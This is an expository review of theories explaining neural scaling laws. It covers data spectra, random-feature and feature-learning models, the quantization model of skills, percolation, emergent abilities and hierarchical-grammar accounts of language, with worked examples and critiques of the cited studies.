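The law for width, the number of units in each layer, has a similar basis. As a network becomes very wide, its predictions approach a limit that does not depend on its random initial weights. At finite width, the predictions scatter around that limit with a variance proportional to 1/width, which adds a proportional amount to the average loss. In a deep network, the number of parameters, N, grows roughly as the square of the width, so the exponent for N is 1/2.

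These arguments need only a smooth approach to a limit, so they should hold for almost any data and architecture. Bahri and colleagues found exponents close to 1 across several datasets, architectures and loss functions. They used models of about 1,000 parameters to test the law for data, and training sets of about 100 examples to test the law for width. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls an exponent of 1 "trivial scaling" and argues that the two kinds of regime always occur together, with an exponent that depends on the data for the resource that limits performance and an exponent of 1 for the other.

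An exponent of 1 therefore reveals little about the data. The exponents for language are much lower, so any explanation of them has to address the resolution-limited regimes. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) used the theory in reverse for models trained on molecules, inferring a dimension of at least 4/0.54, or about 7.4, from a data exponent of 0.54. This calculation assumes the theory is correct, and testing the theory would require a separate measurement of the dimension.

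Bahri and colleagues changed real data to see how the exponent responded. The exponent for data stayed the same when they merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader categories, but changed considerably when they added random noise to the images in CIFAR-10. This would be expected if the exponent came from the inputs and not the labels, since noise gives the images new ways to vary. But the exponent also rose with the width of the network, up to a point, so the data were not the only influence.

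### From a spectrum to a loss curve

The spectral account replaces the dimension of the data with a more detailed description, the variance along each of a series of directions. For a set of images, the first direction is the one in which the images vary most, and each later direction is the one with the most remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. These variances are the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, and the list of them from largest to smallest is the spectrum.

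Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, measured the spectra of CIFAR-10 and of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. From about the tenth eigenvalue onward, both spectra followed an approximate power law:

λ_i ∝ i^(-(1+a))

In both, each additional direction described a little more of the data, with no sharp drop after which one could discard the rest as noise.

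The step from this spectrum to a loss curve is short. Suppose the model has to predict a weighted sum of the data's coordinates, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where x_i has variance λ_i and the weights are random and similar in size. If the model has learned the first n weights and none of the others, its mean squared error is the sum of w_i²λ_i over all i greater than n. Apart from a constant, this is the sum of the eigenvalues it has not yet reached. For large n, an integral gives

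∫ from n to ∞ of x^(-(1+a)) dx = n^(-a)/a

If λ_i = i^(-1.5), for example, then a = 0.5 and the eigenvalues add up to 2.61. After the model has learned 100 directions, the remaining eigenvalues add up to 0.20. After 400 they add up to 0.10, and after 10,000 to 0.02. Learning four times as many directions therefore halves the error. No single direction beyond the hundredth matters much, since the hundredth eigenvalue is only 0.001.

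Other spectra give other curves. If each eigenvalue is half the one before, the error halves with every new direction, so it declines exponentially. If 10,000 directions have equal variance, the error falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the last one. Maloney and colleagues show that data without structure produce no scaling law.

It remains to connect n with the size of the model and dataset. A model with N features can represent at most N directions. A dataset of D examples supplies D equations, which can determine at most D weights. The smaller of the two numbers is the constraint. To make this precise, Maloney and colleagues analyzed a random-feature model, in which the features are fixed random combinations of the data and training adjusts only the final weights. With the right amount of regularization, simulations of this model closely followed

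L = L₀(1/N + 1/D)^a

Suppose L₀ = 1, a = 0.5 and N = 1,000. The loss is 0.045 with 1,000 examples and 0.032 with a million. More data would barely lower it further, because the model's size is now the limit. Raising both N and D from 1,000 to 4,000 halves the loss to 0.022. The best strategy is therefore to increase N and D in proportion, which resembles the Chinchilla rule. However, Maloney and colleagues warn that their analysis may not carry over to models that learn their own features.

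The formula has the same exponent for N and D. Bahri and colleagues explain this by a symmetry in linear models, where choosing random features and choosing random training examples have mathematically equivalent effects. The nearly equal exponents in the Chinchilla refit are compatible with the formula, but the experiment with simplified English is not, because only the exponent for N changed.

### Where the spectrum comes from

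Each image in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 numbers, so the spectrum of the raw images has at most 3,072 eigenvalues. If a model could use only these, its power law would end there. Maloney and colleagues tried to extend the spectrum by converting the images into a larger number of features. Random weighted sums of the pixels added no new directions, but applying a ReLU to each sum did, without any training of the weights. The power law then grew longer as they added features, until the number of images limited it. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) analyzes mathematically how random projections and nonlinear functions change a power-law spectrum.

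The spectrum is also related to the manifold. A kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, has its own spectrum. Bahri and colleagues cite a theorem that the eigenvalues of a kernel on a d-dimensional manifold fall at least as fast as i^(-(1+t/d)), where t is the number of times one can differentiate the kernel. If they fall at exactly this rate, the loss exponent is t/d. A higher dimension then means a flatter spectrum and slower improvement, as in the manifold account. In random-feature models based on images of handwritten digits, the exponents for both data and parameters followed the measured spectrum.

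But a spectrum depends on how the data are represented as well as on the data themselves. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the ReLU layer slightly lowered the exponent a. For WikiText, Maloney and colleagues represented each token by its GPT-2 embedding, so the spectrum describes text as one language model represents it. They did not use it to predict the exponent of a language model's loss curve.

### A scaling law without learned features

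The random-feature model produces a power law and a plateau without learning any features, so Maloney and colleagues concluded that feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws. However, there is evidence that networks that learn features have different exponents from those that don't. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) found that a random-feature model correctly described networks whose features stay fixed, but that networks free to change their features had substantially different exponents for compute. Bahri and colleagues likewise found that trained features scaled noticeably better than random ones.

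A broader objection is that a model can produce the curve from data with the right spectrum without having anything one would call intelligence. The random-feature model is linear regression on fixed features, and Maloney and colleagues summarize its behavior as "power-law in, power-law out". This is a good reason not to treat a smooth loss curve as evidence of growing understanding, but it is less damaging to the spectral account, which is meant only to explain the curve. The account does not explain why natural data have power-law spectra. A power law in the data is also not always necessary, since Barkeshli and colleagues obtained scaling laws from random walks whose data contained no power law.

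It is also uncertain how far these theories apply to large language models. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) calls the connection unclear and says that the contribution of learning dynamics to scaling remains opaque.

### When feature learning changes the exponent

*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) addresses the missing dynamics with a model that trains its features as well as its final weights. One setting controls how fast the features change. When it is zero, the features stay fixed, which researchers call lazy training.

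They describe a task with two numbers, p and β. The eigenvalues of the network's initial kernel fall as i^(-p), and the error that remains after learning the first k directions falls as k^(-pβ). A task is hard if β is below 1, in which case matching the target exactly would require weights whose squares add up to infinity. The example above, with eigenvalues i^(-1.5), has p = 1.5 and pβ = 0.5, so β is 1/3 and the task is hard.

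In lazy training, gradient descent learns each direction at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue. After t steps, it has learned roughly those with eigenvalues above 1/t, which are the first t^(1/p) directions. In the example, it learns 100 directions in 1,000 steps and 400 in 8,000. Halving the error takes eight times as many steps, so the exponent for training time is 1/3. In general, this exponent equals β.

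When the features can change, the kernel grows during training on a hard task, and this speeds up the learning of every direction. Let the loss fall as t^(-χ), with χ still unknown. Bordelon and colleagues show that the kernel then grows as t^(1-χ), so t steps achieve what would have taken about t^(2-χ) steps with fixed features. Putting this number of steps into the lazy law gives a loss of t^(-β(2-χ)). The two expressions for the loss must agree, so χ = β(2 − χ), and therefore

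χ = 2β/(1 + β)

In the example, the exponent for training time rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so halving the error takes four times as many steps instead of eight. For very hard tasks, where β is close to zero, the exponent nearly doubles. For tasks with β above 1, the exponent does not change, although feature learning can still lower the coefficient.

The exponent for model size stays at pβ, which is 0.5 in the example. If compute is proportional to model size times training steps, the best exponent for compute is ab/(a+b), as it was for the Chinchilla formula. The compute exponent rises from 0.20 to 0.25, so halving the loss takes 16 times as much compute instead of 32.

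Feature learning left the exponent for model size unchanged partly because of how Bordelon and colleagues built their model. Training could recombine and rescale the N initial features but not create features outside their span. Without this restriction, a model with a single feature could have fitted the target perfectly. The result is therefore weak evidence about how feature learning affects this exponent in real networks.

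The prediction for training time is easier to test. Bordelon and colleagues trained nonlinear networks to reproduce functions on a circle, where they could set β by changing either the function or the network's activation units. For a standard ReLU network, a function whose kth frequency has strength 1/k gives β = 0.5, so the exponent should rise from 0.5 to 0.67. The predictions were accurate across the values of β they tried, above and below 1, and a coincidental match is unlikely because they varied β in two independent ways.

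Bordelon and colleagues then tested the formula on two enlarged image datasets. It described training well on MNIST-1M, a set of artificially generated handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M, which is based on CIFAR-10, the loss followed the prediction at first but later fell faster than predicted. They suggest that real networks may learn features that are not combinations of their initial ones, which the model does not allow.

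Bordelon and colleagues also report that real datasets usually have β below 1. If so, theories with fixed features underestimate the exponent for training time on most practical tasks. β and p still come from the initial spectrum, but the spectrum no longer gives the exponent directly. They did not test the formula on language, and they studied squared error and plain gradient descent, while most modern models train with cross-entropy and adaptive optimizers, which rescale each parameter's updates.

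## Smooth curves from many separate skills

In the spectral theories, a model improves by learning one direction in the data after another, and no single direction matters much. But language models sometimes seem to gain an ability all at once, with a larger model succeeding at a task that a smaller one fails. Another group of theories assumes that learning happens in such jumps. If a model learns thousands of separate skills, each abruptly and the rare ones last, its average loss can still follow a smooth power law.

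### A learner that only memorizes

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) looked for the simplest model with this behavior. Each example is a single item, such as a word, with a fixed label, such as whether it is a noun. The learner stores each item with its label, so it gets an item wrong only the first time it appears.

After D examples, an item with probability p is still unseen with probability (1 − p)^D. The chance of an error on the next example is therefore the sum of p(1 − p)^D over all items. An item has almost certainly appeared if p is much larger than 1/D and almost certainly has not if p is much smaller, so the error is roughly the total probability of the items with p below 1/D.

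Suppose the kth most common item has a probability proportional to k^(-(a+1)), which is called a Zipf distribution. The boundary between seen and unseen items is then at a rank n where n^(-(a+1)) is about 1/D, so n is about D^(1/(a+1)). By the same integral as for the spectrum, the items beyond rank n have a total probability proportional to n^(-a). Substituting for n gives

error ∝ D^(-a/(a+1))

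The exponent is 0.5 when a = 1 and 0.09 when a = 0.1. In the second case, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data.

Other distributions give different curves. With a fixed number of equally common items, the error falls exponentially. If the probabilities fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D, a power law much steeper than those of language models. In this model, an exponent well below 1 requires a long tail of rare items.

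Hutter also tried the formula on the first 20,469 words of a book. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at first, but the error later fell faster because the list of words was finite. Word frequencies in ordinary text also have a value of *a* close to zero, where the formula predicts almost no improvement. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, though he believes it captures a true reason for the scaling laws. The model doesn't generalize to new items and has no size to vary.

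### From memorized items to skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the items with skills, which it calls quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small procedure, such as adding two numbers. The paper assumes that a network either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently used skills first, and that the frequencies follow a power law.

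Let skill k be necessary for a share of predictions proportional to k^(-(a+1)). In the simplest case, each prediction depends on one skill, and learning any skill lowers the loss on its predictions by the same amount. After the network has learned n skills, the reducible loss is proportional to the total frequency of the rest:

L − E ∝ n^(-a)

If a = 0.4, doubling the number of skills removes 24 percent of the reducible loss.

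The exponents for N and D depend on how many skills each resource can support. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the exponent for parameters is a. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs to see a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it. The rarest skill it can learn then has a frequency proportional to 1/D, so n grows as D^(1/(a+1)), as in Hutter's model, and the exponent for data is a/(a+1). Doubling the number of skills takes twice the parameters but, at a = 0.4, 2.6 times the data, because the additional skills are rarer. The exponent for training steps is also a/(a+1) if the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

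*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses this picture to derive a joint law for models trained on the same text several times. Repeating the text does not add new rare skills, so the number of skills a model learns depends on both its size and the amount of unique text. The benefit of a larger model also depends on both.

### The sparse parity experiment

To test the theory, Michaud and colleagues built a task from separate skills with known frequencies. Each skill was computing the parity of 3 bits, meaning whether they contain an odd or an even number of 1s. The dataset had 500 subtasks, each using its own 3 positions in a string of 100 random bits. Another 500 bits, only one of which was on at a time, indicated which subtask to solve. If subtask 2 used positions 5, 40 and 71, for example, the network had to ignore the other 97 bits. Knowing only one or two of the relevant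 bits doesn't help, because the answer still depends on the rest.

The frequencies followed k^(-1.4), so a was 0.4. The most common subtask made up about a third of the examples, and the rarest about 1 in 17,000. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 ReLU units. Michaud and colleagues measured the effect of data by training a sufficiently wide network on 10,000 to 5 million examples.

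On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped sharply. The drops came at different times, so the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, as the theory requires. Networks solved more subtasks when they were larger or trained on more data, roughly in order of the subtasks' frequency.

The exponents matched less well. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.29 at a = 0.4, but the measured exponent was about 0.45. Michaud and colleagues found that the time to learn a subtask grew as its frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1, so rare subtasks took less time than expected. That alone would raise the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. The finite number of subtasks probably explains part of the remaining gap, because the loss must reach zero once all 500 are learned. Between the 10th and the 100th subtask, the total frequency of the subtasks not yet learned falls with an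 average exponent of about 0.6 instead of 0.4.

Rare subtasks may have been learned faster than expected from their frequency because Michaud and colleagues used Adam, an adaptive optimizer. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), learning time is inversely proportional to frequency only under plain gradient descent, where a skill's training signal is proportional to how often it appears.

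They also repeated the experiment with other values of a. The exponent for parameters was below a when a was small and above it when a was large. The exponent for data was well above the prediction when a was small, which they attribute to stopping the runs early to avoid overfitting. When they also counted subtasks learned after the stopping point, the number learned did grow roughly as D^(1/(a+1)). The experiment therefore supports the mechanism more strongly than it supports the exact exponents, and it shows only that the mechanism works on data designed to fit it.

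The theory can be tested on language models without knowing a in advance. If the exponent for parameters is a, the exponent for data should be a/(a+1), which is always smaller. Chinchilla's published exponents roughly agree, since 0.34 for parameters implies 0.25 for data and the reported value was 0.28. But the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives 0.35 for parameters, which implies 0.26 for data, well below the refitted 0.37. Kaplan's exponent for data was also larger than the one for parameters. In the experiment with simplified English, only the exponent for parameters rose, although under the formula both should rise.

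*Physics of Skill Learning* likewise reports that the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the exponents for parameters and steps are equal.

### The search for skills in a language model

Ordinary text does not come divided into subtasks, so Michaud and colleagues looked for signs of them by measuring the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. If a token depends on one skill, its loss should drop at one model size and change little at others. Some tokens followed this pattern, but for most the loss fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that these tokens draw on several skills.

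This explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because it attributes an abrupt curve to one skill and a gradual curve to many. The paper acknowledges that modeling gradual improvement as a smooth process, without separate skills, might be simpler. It also used only one training run for each model size, so some of the abrupt drops may be noise.

Michaud and colleagues then tried to identify individual skills from gradients. The gradient of the loss on a token shows how changing each parameter slightly would affect that loss. Two predictions that rely on the same part of the network should have similar gradients. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted almost perfectly and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients. Many groups were coherent. In one, the model had to continue a numerical sequence, although the tokens differed.

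The size of each group gave a rough estimate of how often the model used the corresponding skill. The Pythia models' loss fell as a power of parameter count, with an exponent of 0.083, so group size should follow a power law in rank with an exponent of −1.083. The measured exponent was about −1.24. Michaud and colleagues consider this compatible with the predicted value because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

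However, an uncertainty of 0.2 means a could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. That range includes both Kaplan's 0.076 and the 0.35 from the Chinchilla refit, so the test can hardly distinguish between published exponents. When Michaud and colleagues applied the same method to sparse parity, they got a slope of about −1.1, while the true slope was −1.4.

More seriously, they did not establish the frequencies independently of the loss curve. They took the expected slope from the curve, then checked whether the groups were compatible with it. The groups also came only from tokens the model could already predict, whereas the shape of the curve depends on the skills it has yet to learn. A convincing test would measure the frequencies in the text first and predict the exponent from them. *Neural Scaling Universality* makes a similar demand of all theories that derive scaling laws from power laws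 in the data, and argues that the link between these theories' simplified tasks and real training is poorly established.

It is also unclear whether the groups are skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that the groups often don't correspond to anything interpretable, and that the theory treats skills as independent even though some may build on others. Michaud and colleagues themselves suggest that a hierarchy of skills might be more realistic.

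### Clusters from percolation

The quantization model assumes power-law frequencies without explaining them. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) tried to derive them from percolation theory, which studies how randomly connected points form clusters. The points are all possible inputs, arranged on a grid with many dimensions. Brill links two neighboring points if the same function gives the right output for both, and treats the links as random, each with probability p.

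When p is small, the points form separate clusters, the discrete skills, each with its own function to learn. When p is well above a critical threshold, one cluster contains most of the linked points, and the task is to approximate a single function on a manifold, as Sharma and Kaplan proposed. One theory can therefore account for both discrete skills and manifold approximation. At the threshold, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(-5/2) in any grid with at least six dimensions.

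Brill then ranks the clusters by size. The chance that a randomly chosen point belongs to a cluster of size s or larger is proportional to s^(-1/2), and Brill takes a cluster's rank k to be proportional to this chance. So s is proportional to k^(-2), which means a = 1 and the exponent for data is 0.5.

This step is questionable, because a randomly chosen point is more likely to fall in a large cluster than in a small one. If each cluster counts only once, the number of clusters of size s or larger is proportional to s^(-3/2), so the size of the kth largest cluster is proportional to k^(-2/3). The sizes then decline too slowly with rank for the quantization model's formula to apply.

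Brill's simulations matched the predicted scaling laws well across 50 random seeds. But they do not settle this question, because he grew each cluster outward from a starting point, which favors large clusters in the same way. He also used a form of nearest-neighbor regression and left tests on neural networks for later.

Brill compares his exponent for data with the 0.37 from the Chinchilla refit and concludes that language models could still learn somewhat more efficiently from data. His exponent for model size is 1 if a model's effective capacity is proportional to its number of parameters, and 0.39 if capacity is proportional to the network's width. The 0.39 is close to the measured 0.35, but the theory does not determine which assumption is right. It also lacks a mechanism that would bring real data close to the threshold. Brill suggests that this happens because people choose datasets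 on which learning is both possible and useful.

### When a benchmark score jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In the quantization model, a test score jumps if all the questions depend on one skill, or on several skills of similar frequency. The score rises gradually if the skills range from common to rare.

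The overall loss hardly changes when a model learns a rare skill. With a = 0.4 and an unlimited list of skills, the thousandth skill is needed for about 1 in 50,000 predictions. Learning it could raise the model's score on a specialized test from zero to perfect while removing only 0.002 percent of the initial reducible loss.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued instead in 2023 that many jumps come from the way researchers score the answers, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts. Suppose an answer is 10 tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. A model whose average loss on those tokens is x produces the whole answer with probability e^(-10x).

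| Loss per token (nats) | Typical probability of each token | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The loss halves from each row to the next, but the score stays near zero for the first two rows and then climbs quickly. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that such a curve looks more like a jump when researchers test only a few model sizes. Giving partial credit for each correct token would make the improvement look gradual. But the change from 2 percent to 61 percent is real for a user who needs the whole answer.

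Changing the metric removes some jumps in performance but not all of them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that performance is still discontinuous on tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval. It measured accuracy and two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three improved markedly only after the training loss fell below a threshold.

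### How well loss predicts other results

Even a jump would be easy to forecast if it always came at the same loss. Lourie and colleagues tested a common forecasting method, which assumes that performance is linear in some simple transformation of the loss, and found that it worked on only 18 of 46 tasks. They counted S-shaped curves as failures because such curves are hard to extrapolate from small models. The result therefore shows how often one simple formula works, and larger models may still do better on many of the other tasks.

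The choice of text for measuring the loss can also distort a comparison. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by plotting their test scores against their losses. Changing the text used to measure the loss changed the losses but not the scores. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, both sets of models followed the same curve when the loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 appeared much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the same switch reversed which training data looked better.

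Results also differed between studies. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two earlier studies had in common, using C4 to measure the loss in both. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study seemed to find no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers run the tests, and Lourie and colleagues think better methods may reduce it. Their evidence comes from only two projects, which may share biases.

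The usual way to forecast accuracy is to predict an intermediate quantity from compute, such as the probability of the correct answer, and then predict accuracy from that quantity. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) tries to improve the forecasts by fitting accuracy directly to training compute.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still uses the loss but argues that averaging it discards too much information. It trains a neural network to forecast a language model's scores from its loss on individual tokens and its earlier scores. This makes sense if the quantization model is roughly right, because two models could then have the same average loss but different skills. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical losses can perform very differently on other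 tasks.

Developers often need to know only which of several datasets is best. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* also describes DataDecide, one of the two studies that Lourie and colleagues compared. DataDecide trained small models on 25 collections of text. Measures based on the probability of the correct answer predicted how the collections would rank for a model with 1 billion parameters, using 0.01 percent of the compute needed to train models of that size. A predicted ranking can be right even when the predicted scores are wrong, because it depends only on their order.

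## Predicting the exponents of language from its recursive structure

Hutter's learner and the quantization model depend only on how often each item or skill occurs, so shuffling the items would change nothing. In language, order matters, and the word that best predicts the next one may be several clauses back. Some researchers have therefore tried to derive the exponent from how strongly words depend on each other at different distances. The recursive nesting of phrases and clauses may be one source of this dependence.

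### Why nesting can keep distant words related

*Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (Lin and Tegmark, 2016) compares two ways of generating a sequence of symbols. It measures the dependence between two symbols by their mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

In a Markov process, the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. Information about an early symbol can reach a later one only through the symbols in between, and each step loses some of it. Lin and Tegmark proved that the mutual information in a finite Markov process falls exponentially with distance, or in special cases settles at a constant, but never follows a power law. The same holds for standard hidden Markov models. A process with a longer memory could approximate a power law over a limited range, but with only four symbols and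 a memory of 1,000 steps, it would need more than 10⁶⁰² parameters.

A recursive grammar starts with one symbol, replaces it with several new ones that depend on it, then replaces each of those, and so on. These replacements form a tree, and two symbols far apart in the finished sequence may be only a few steps apart on the tree.

Suppose there are two symbols, A and B, and each symbol produces two children that each match it 95 percent of the time. The correlation between parent and child is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the nearest common ancestor of two symbols in the sequence is d levels up, the path between them has 2d steps, so their correlation is 0.9^(2d), or 0.81^d. On average, they are 2^(d-1) positions apart. The last column of the table shows the correlation at the same distance in a Markov chain where each symbol matches the previous one 95 percent of the time.

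| Levels up to the common ancestor | Average distance | Correlation in the tree | Correlation in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 64 | 0.23 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 512 | 0.12 | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ |

Each extra level doubles the distance and multiplies the correlation by 0.81. Since 2^(-0.30) is 0.81, the correlation falls as the distance to the power −0.30. In general, if each level multiplies the distance by q and the correlation by r, the correlation falls as the distance to the power −ln(1/r)/ln q. The power law requires both that the correlation falls exponentially along the tree and that the distance grows exponentially with the tree's depth.

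Lin and Tegmark found that mutual information fell roughly as a power law with distance in English and French text, in music by Bach and in a human chromosome. Some of the long-range dependence seemed to come mostly from poems in the French sample and from markup code in the Wikipedia sample. Their theorem about grammars establishes only that some recursive grammars produce power laws. Others are equivalent to hidden Markov processes, which don't.

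### How more data reveals deeper levels

Deriving a power law in loss from a power law in correlations takes a further argument, which came from the random hierarchy model. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced this artificial grammar to study how much data deep networks need. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) used it to study next-token prediction in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*.

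One version of the grammar has three levels, with 32 symbols at each. Each symbol can turn into any of eight pairs of lower-level symbols. The pairs are chosen at random when the grammar is set up, and no two symbols share a pair. Three rounds of replacement turn one symbol into a sequence of eight tokens. The model has to predict the last token from the other seven.

A longer context leaves fewer possibilities for the last token. Of 32 possibilities, an average of 8.7 remain when only the token just before it is known, 3.1 when the previous three are known, and 1.7 when all seven are known. But the correlations that make more distant tokens useful are weaker. In this grammar, they shrink by a factor of 8 with each level up the tree.

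A model can learn a correlation only if it stands out from chance variation in the training data. With D examples, this variation is proportional to D^(-1/2), so detecting a correlation 8 times smaller takes 64 times as many examples. Up to a constant factor, the three levels become detectable at 256, about 16,000 and about 1 million examples. A finite dataset therefore acts like a limited context window. The model may receive all seven tokens, but it can use only those whose correlations it can detect.

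A network can also use these correlations to find the hidden symbols. Pairs that come from the same hidden symbol all have the same statistical relation to the last token, so the network can learn to treat them as synonyms. Replacing each pair with its hidden symbol leaves a sequence half as long that follows the same kind of rules, and the network can repeat the process one level up. This takes far less data than memorizing whole sequences. With a fourth level, the grammar could produce about 10¹⁵ different 16-token sequences, but about 67 million examples would be enough to detect the correlations.

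When Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on this data, the loss fell in steps near the predicted dataset sizes. When they shortened the context window, the loss leveled off earlier, which supports the idea that the gains came from using more distant tokens.

With many levels, the steps approximate a power law. In this grammar, each new level takes 64 times as much data as the one before and removes about three-quarters of the remaining reducible loss. Since 64^(-1/3) is 1/4, the exponent is 1/3. Changing the grammar's rules changes the exponent, which falls to 0.22 if each symbol has 11 possible pairs instead of 8.

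In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) gave the k-th most common rule a frequency proportional to k^(-(a+1)), as in the quantization model. For classifying whole sequences, the error eventually fell with Hutter's exponent, a/(a+1), although the hierarchy delayed this stage. For next-token prediction, the frequencies changed the details of the curve but not its long-run exponent, which still came from the hierarchy. So a skewed distribution of rules in the data need not determine the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues applied the skewed frequencies to only one level at a time, though they expect the conclusion to hold when every level has them.

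In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and Sclocchi (2025) found that convolutional networks improved faster than transformers on this kind of data. Convolutional networks apply the same local operation at every position, which matches the way the grammar generates its sequences.

### From an artificial grammar to real text

Cagnetta and Wyart conjectured that the link between dataset size and usable context also holds for real text. In transformers trained on Shakespeare's plays and on Wikipedia articles, they found that the loss leveled off at a dataset size that depended on the length of the context window, and that they could estimate this size from the correlations in the text. In 2026, Cagnetta and colleagues turned the conjecture into a theory that predicts the exponent from two statistics of the text, without using a grammar.

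The first statistic describes how much context helps. Let H_n be the loss of a perfect predictor that sees only the previous n tokens. It falls toward the irreducible loss E as n grows, and the theory assumes that it does so as a power law:

H_n − E ∝ n^(-γ)

The second describes how correlation fades with distance. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, one measures how often the second token appears n positions after the first, and subtracts the frequency expected if they were unrelated. The results form a matrix whose largest singular value measures the strength of its strongest pattern. The theory assumes that this value falls as n^(-β).

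With D training tokens, the noise in these counts is again proportional to D^(-1/2). A model can therefore detect patterns only up to the distance where n^(-β) has fallen to about D^(-1/2). Solving for n gives the model's horizon, the longest context it can use:

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

If the model makes good use of everything within its horizon, its loss is close to H at n*. Substituting n* into the first law gives

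L − E ∝ D^(-γ/(2β))

In this theory, more data lowers the loss by extending the horizon. The predicted exponent, γ/(2β), holds only if the model learns quickly within the horizon. If the error from poor use of nearby tokens falls as D^(-δ), the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues expect δ to be smaller than γ/(2β) in shallow networks and in models that count short phrases. For a transformer trained on one of their datasets, their estimates of δ exceeded γ/(2β) at every context length they tested, up to 12 tokens.

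### Predicted and observed exponents

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on WikiText and on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured β by counting tokens. They could not measure γ this way, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so they trained language models and measured how the loss fell from one position in the context to the next. These losses are always at least as high as H_n, and at short context lengths they approached a stable curve as the training set grew.

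To measure the exponent for data, the researchers trained transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of text, tuning the training settings for each dataset size. The basic model had about 98 million parameters. They also tried larger models, with up to 600 million parameters for WikiText, to check that the amount of data was the only limit on performance.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
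| γ, from the benefit of context | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β, from the decay of correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed, first 5 dataset sizes | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed, first 8 dataset sizes | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Observed, first 12 dataset sizes | 0.149 to 0.175 | no data |

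The observed ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. For TinyStories, β = 0.88 means that doubling the horizon takes about 3.4 times as much data, and γ = 0.325 means that this lowers the loss by about 20 percent.

The theory correctly predicts a lower exponent for WikiText than for TinyStories, which is better evidence than a single match. However, two datasets are a small sample, and people wrote only one of them. The observed exponent for TinyStories also drifts downward as the fit includes larger datasets, and with 12 of them the interval lies entirely below the central prediction of 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the horizon approaches the length of the context window, but a curve approaching its floor would flatten in the same way.

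A more demanding test compares the curves of loss against amount of data at each context length. The theory predicts that these curves will coincide if one multiplies the loss at context length n by n^γ and divides the amount of data by n^(2β). The curves for the GPT-2-style models matched closely, and the match became visibly worse when Cagnetta and colleagues moved β outside its measured range. The exception was a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves matched best with β at about 0.65. That value would give an exponent of 0.25, but the model's overall loss still followed the predicted 0.185. They did not explain this discrepancy.

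The formula has no adjustable constants, but γ is not fully independent of the models. It is calculated from how loss varies with context, instead of with data, in trained networks of the same kind as those whose exponent it predicts. Two very different systems, Mamba (a neural network that isn't a transformer) and infini-gram (which predicts from counts of matching passages in the training text), gave similar curves. This makes it more plausible that γ is a property of the text.

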